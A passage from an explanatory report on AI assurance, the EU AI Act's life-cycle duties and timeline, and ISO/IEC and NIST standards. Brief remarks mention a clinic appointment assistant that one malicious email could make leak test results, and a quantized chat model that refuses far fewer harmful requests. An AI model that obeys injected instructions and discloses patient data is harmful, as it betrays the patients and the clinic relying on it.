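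Self-assessment is cheaper than an outside assessment and can begin before there is a product to examine. But it has the same conflict of interest as an internal audit, and even honest assessors may not know the answers. For instance, a company that bought its training data may not know whether the people in it consented.

Metrics are scarcer for some requirements than for others. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) examined 63 publications on the seven European requirements. Fairness has the most metrics, and there are several for safety, robustness and privacy. Transparency has few. For human agency and accountability, the survey found mainly questions to ask, such as whether a person can stop the system or whether an auditor can trace its decisions.

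They know of no metrics for societal and environmental well-being, but this overlooks the 2021 formula for carbon emissions described earlier. They may have missed it because their search terms included "bias", "fairness" and "transparency" but not "energy", "privacy" or "safety". Those terms probably also made fairness look more dominant than it is. The lack of a method does seem real for effects on culture or creative work.

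Even where metrics and software exist, there can be little evidence of how well they work. McCormack and Bendechache cite a study of age bias in the screening of job applicants that used two fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Both needed so much human effort that the researcher judged them impractical for real use. In a comparison by the developers of Fairkit-learn, students who used it found models with a better balance of fairness and accuracy than students who used AI Fairness 360 or scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library. Most of the 226 tools lack such comparisons.

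### Third-party assurance

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a procedure for outside assessors. They borrow the term "assurance" from accounting. In their usage, an audit examines a system's results, usually after deployment, while assurance also examines how people built the system and can start during planning. The procedure has four steps:

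1. The assessor finds out who fills each of six roles, from leaders to affected communities.
2. The assessor interviews these people about each stage of the life cycle and collects data, code, models and documents.
3. For each topic, the assessor rates both the process and its outcome on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".
4. The assessor writes a report with an overall grade and recommendations, based on what the next level up requires.

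One topic in the planning stage is whether the system fits the organisation. The assessor rates the process by asking whether the team looked at how people do the task today, and the outcome by asking whether the system is better than the existing arrangement. The lowest overall grade goes to systems the assessor did not get enough access to, so a company can't earn a better grade by withholding its records.

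Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two real systems. One, at a large private firm, tagged business documents and was no longer in use. The other, at a public agency, was meant to help allocate housing assistance and was still being tested. They interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second.

The interviews revealed problems that a test of the model would have missed. One interviewee said the firm had built the document tool because the business was eager to show that it was doing something with AI. In one of the two projects, the team had not properly consulted the future users, and a designer called the result something "no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out.

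Kim and colleagues also presented the procedure to six experts in assurance, auditing or governance, who mostly considered it sound and usable. But the experts were judging a ten-minute presentation and had not used the procedure. Some thought it would need changes for systems built on another company's model, and one found it less suitable for general-purpose AI.

The trial tested only part of the procedure. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they couldn't test how well the procedure assesses outcomes. They interviewed nobody from the communities the systems affected. They also used the interviews about the first system to design the rating scale, so the housing system was the only one they assessed with a scale they had already drafted. The assessors belonged to the research team, whose work received funding from PwC, an accounting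 firm.

It is also unclear why a company would volunteer for third-party assurance. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it, because internal teams know the business and the system better. Kim and colleagues suggest doing the assessment early, when problems are cheaper to fix and the people who made the decisions are still there. The housing project had already gone through three teams. Kim and colleagues also propose studying whether publishing the reports regularly would put pressure on companies.

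To find out whether the procedure improves systems, researchers would have to randomly assign organisations to use it or not, and follow their systems over several years. Kim and colleagues describe such a study but leave it to future work.

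## Which life-cycle duties have become law or standards?

In the European Union, much of what the surveys recommend will become a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, but not before December 2027. The surveys by Kaur, Liu, Li and their colleagues were all published before the EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. The Act requires companies to do and record certain work at almost every stage of the life cycle, but companies largely decide how accurate or robust a system has to be.

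High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, mentions sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding on loans. The second is AI systems in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, if safety depends on the system and the law requires an outside check of the product. The bank's loan model would be in the first group and the skin-lesion model normally in the second. The clinic's appointment assistant is probably in neither, even though one malicious email could make it leak test results.

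### Duties at each stage

The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system and sell it under their own name, from deployers, who use it. Their main duties for high-risk systems look like this:

| Stage | Duty | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Whole life cycle | Identify, assess and reduce risks; run a quality management system | 9, 17 |
| Data | Know the data's origin, look for bias and gaps, use sufficiently representative data | 10 |
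| Design and building | Write technical documentation; build in automatic logging and ways for people to intervene | 11, 12, 14 |
| Testing | Test against metrics and thresholds set in advance; reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; assess conformity before release | 9, 15, 43 |
| Deployment | Supply instructions (provider); appoint competent people to oversee the system (deployer) | 13, 26 |
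| Operation | Keep logs for at least six months, monitor performance, report serious incidents | 19, 26, 72, 73 |
| Retirement | No general duty, but the provider keeps the documentation for ten years after release | 18 |

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, describes risk management as a continuous process throughout the entire life cycle. Risk management therefore starts before Li and colleagues' first stage, data preparation. But a provider doesn't have to ask whether the clinic would be better off with its nurses than with an AI system.

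The data duty in Article 10 might have helped the skin-lesion company. It requires data with suitable statistical properties for the people the provider intends the system for. If 40% of these people have dark skin but only 5% of the photographs show it, the dataset will be hard to defend, though the Act sets no minimum share. To check for bias, the company may need data on ethnicity, which EU law normally protects strictly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lets providers use such data if nothing else works, but they must delete it after correcting the bias. If the clinic's patients change two years later, the company may have to collect the data again.

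The Act also requires human oversight. A provider has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can override or stop it, and can stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment could override every suggestion, but many still followed wrong ones. The Act doesn't expressly require anyone to measure how often people follow wrong suggestions.

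After release, providers must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* sets out. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, one purpose is to let providers use this experience to improve the system and how they develop it. This is close to the feedback loop that Li and colleagues wanted. But providers can't analyse data that don't exist, such as whether the applicants a bank rejected would have repaid.

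The Act also deals with systems that have several suppliers better than the surveys do. The provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models or tools must agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the provider will get. Since the 2026 amendment, breaking this rule can lead to a fine. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model.

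### When the duties apply

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* includes the dates as amended in 2026. The last row comes from the amendment itself.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency rules |
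| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses by 16 months and those for regulated products by a year. The EU did this because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, providers therefore don't yet have to meet the duties in the first table. The EU didn't postpone the chapter on monitoring after sale, but that duty covers only high-risk systems, and the EU did postpone the rules that define them.

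Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. People who want strict rules have a different reason to object, because systems already on the market may escape the duties for much longer than the new dates suggest.

Outside the public sector, a high-risk system released before the relevant date comes under the new duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the skin-lesion company releases its model in July 2028, for example, it can sell identical copies in 2035 without meeting the Act's high-risk duties, although medical-device law still applies. If it retrains the model on more photographs of dark skin, a regulator might consider this a significant change, and the company would then have to comply in full.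 The rule could therefore discourage the company from retraining the model, even though the model needs it.

### What is voluntary and what is missing

| Recommendation in the surveys | Status for high-risk systems in the EU |
|---|---|
| Data provenance, bias checks, documentation, monitoring, human intervention | Duty |
| Defences against poisoned data and manipulated inputs | Duty where appropriate |
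| Sharing incident reports | Duty to report serious incidents to authorities; wider sharing is voluntary |
| Explaining individual decisions | Duty for many Annex III uses, if an affected person asks |
| Outside audits | Duty for many regulated products and some biometric systems; otherwise voluntary |
| Saving energy, involving affected groups in design | Voluntary |
| Acceptance, reproducibility by outsiders | Neither |
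| Particular techniques, such as federated learning or adversarial training | Neither, though a company may use them to fulfil a duty |

The bank could therefore assess its own loan model, which creates a conflict of interest. Privacy is missing from the table because an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, covers most of it.

Environmental well-being, one of Liu and colleagues' six dimensions, is mostly voluntary. The Act encourages codes of conduct that cover it and requires the Commission to request standards on saving energy and other resources. Providers of general-purpose models must document their model's known or estimated energy consumption. But the Act doesn't limit the energy use of a high-risk system, so there is no legal limit to compare with the result of the formula for carbon emissions.

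Another gap is that the Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into use, except for tests in real-world conditions. It's unclear whether that exception covers a test that reaches real websites by mistake, as Anthropic's did in July 2026.

The law also includes bans, reporting deadlines and fines, which the surveys mostly lack. It bans nine practices, including emotion recognition at work. A developer who follows the surveys would try to make such a system fairer and more robust, but no improvement would make it legal. Providers normally have to report a serious incident within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died. A company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

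### ISO and NIST

Three widely used documents from 2023 are voluntary. Two come from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and the third from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

**ISO/IEC 5338** describes the processes of an AI project. It reuses the processes of ordinary systems and software engineering, from defining what stakeholders need to disposing of the system, and adjusts many of them for AI. It also adds three processes: acquiring knowledge about the field, preparing data, and continuous validation, which means checking whether a system in use still performs well enough. The skin-lesion company's engineers could use it to plan who does what and when.

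**ISO/IEC 42001** requires an organisation's management to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, check its own performance and correct mistakes. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from, and an organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the decision. An independent body can certify the organisation, but the certificate covers the management system and doesn't show that any particular model is accurate.

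**The NIST AI Risk Management Framework** groups its advice under four functions:

- *Govern*: decide who is responsible and build a culture that takes risk seriously.
- *Map*: work out what the system is for, whom it could affect and whether to go ahead at all.
- *Measure*: test and track the risks.
- *Manage*: decide which risks to treat first, and respond to them.

NIST covers the start and end of the life cycle, which the surveys tend to miss, by including a go/no-go decision and safe decommissioning. In the 2023 version, NIST also asks organisations to assess environmental effects.

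A company could use all three together. For example, it could use NIST's framework to help decide that unequal accuracy across skin tones is a serious risk, ISO/IEC 42001 to make a manager responsible for that risk, and ISO/IEC 5338 to place the checks in the project plan. But none of the three specifies how large a difference in accuracy is acceptable. NIST explicitly leaves the tolerable level of risk to the organisation.

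### European harmonised standards

A harmonised standard has more legal force. Companies don't have to follow it, but if they do, authorities presume that they comply with the duties it covers. This presumption applies only once the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal, so a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't provide it.

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that both bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, one standard was ready and the rest were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

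The finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it takes legal effect. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything" and gives companies a clearer way to show that they meet Article 17. It helps because a quality management system has to include procedures for data, testing and monitoring, but a company can follow a well-documented procedure and still approve a poor model. The standards still in development might specify what counts as good data or a robust system.

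The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans, three months before the first providers need a plan.

### One requirement from method to duty

In Li and colleagues' metamorphic test for robustness, a harmless change to the input may change the output by at most a threshold *t*. They don't set a value for *t* and leave the tester to choose one.

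ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of a neural network. An engineer might prove, for instance, that no change in brightness up to a certain limit alters a diagnosis. The engineer still has to choose that limit. The European standard meant to cover robustness isn't finished.

The EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold for robustness. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of robustness and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. The Commission only has to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Recital 74*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose.

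Article 9 requires providers to test against thresholds they have set beforehand, so a less robust model can pass while a more robust one fails. Suppose two companies test how many diagnoses change when a photograph is slightly blurred. The first allows 2%, measures 3% and fails. The second allows 10%, measures 8% and passes. Article 13 reduces the problem by requiring instructions that state the level of robustness the provider tested for, so a hospital could compare the two products if both companies used the same test. An outside assessor could also reject the 10% limit, but some systems, such as loan models, usually have no outside assessor.

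The word "robustness" also means different things in the EU's AI Act and in machine-learning research. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to reconcile the two in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. Liu and colleagues' chapter on robustness is mostly about deliberate attacks, which the AI Act puts under cybersecurity. A high-risk system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on digital products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the 2026 amendment repeated it in the AI Act to make it easier to find. Adversarial training, the best-known robustness method in the surveys, may therefore matter most under the Cyber Resilience Act.

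Without a threshold, checklists tend to record whether a document exists. One of the yes-or-no checks in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* is whether the company has completed and recorded robustness tests. A company whose system failed every test could truthfully answer yes. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define these three terms, and matches them with engineering practices such as running software in isolated containers.

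A single number for all systems would make little sense, since a change of 8/255 per pixel can't be applied to a loan application. Standards for particular products could set numbers, though, and the EU already uses one elsewhere in the Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

### Compressed models and small devices

Neither the AI Act nor the 2026 amendment mentions compressed models or devices with little memory or power. The Act does require providers to describe the hardware the system is meant to run on and state the computing resources it needs. ISO/IEC 42001 does mention edge computing and devices with constrained resources, in its guidance on documenting computing resources.

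The general duties still apply. They cover the system a company sells, so if a fall-detecting wristband counts as high-risk, its maker has to show that the compressed model on the wrist is accurate. Results for the original model on a large computer wouldn't be enough.

The Act is less clear about compression after release. If the provider hadn't planned the change and it affects compliance, it counts as a substantial modification and the system needs a new assessment. Anyone else who makes such a change to a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. But repeating the tests may be the only way to find out whether compression affected compliance, and the Act doesn't specify which tests to repeat.

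Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Rounding a chat model's weights to four bits takes a tiny fraction of that, so a volunteer could publish the rounded copy without taking on a provider's duties, even if it refuses far fewer harmful requests than the original.

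Small devices may also lack the space to store the logs the Act requires. If the wristband makes one prediction a minute and each log entry takes 16 bytes, six months of entries need about 4.2 MB (60 × 24 × 183 × 16 bytes). The Arduino board described earlier has 1 MB for everything. The Act requires logs of events that matter for risk and monitoring, so the maker could probably record only alarms and faults. But then, if someone fell and no alarm went off, nobody could look up what the model had calculated. Sending the full log to a phone or server would solve this, but would give up some of the privacy that local processing was meant to protect.
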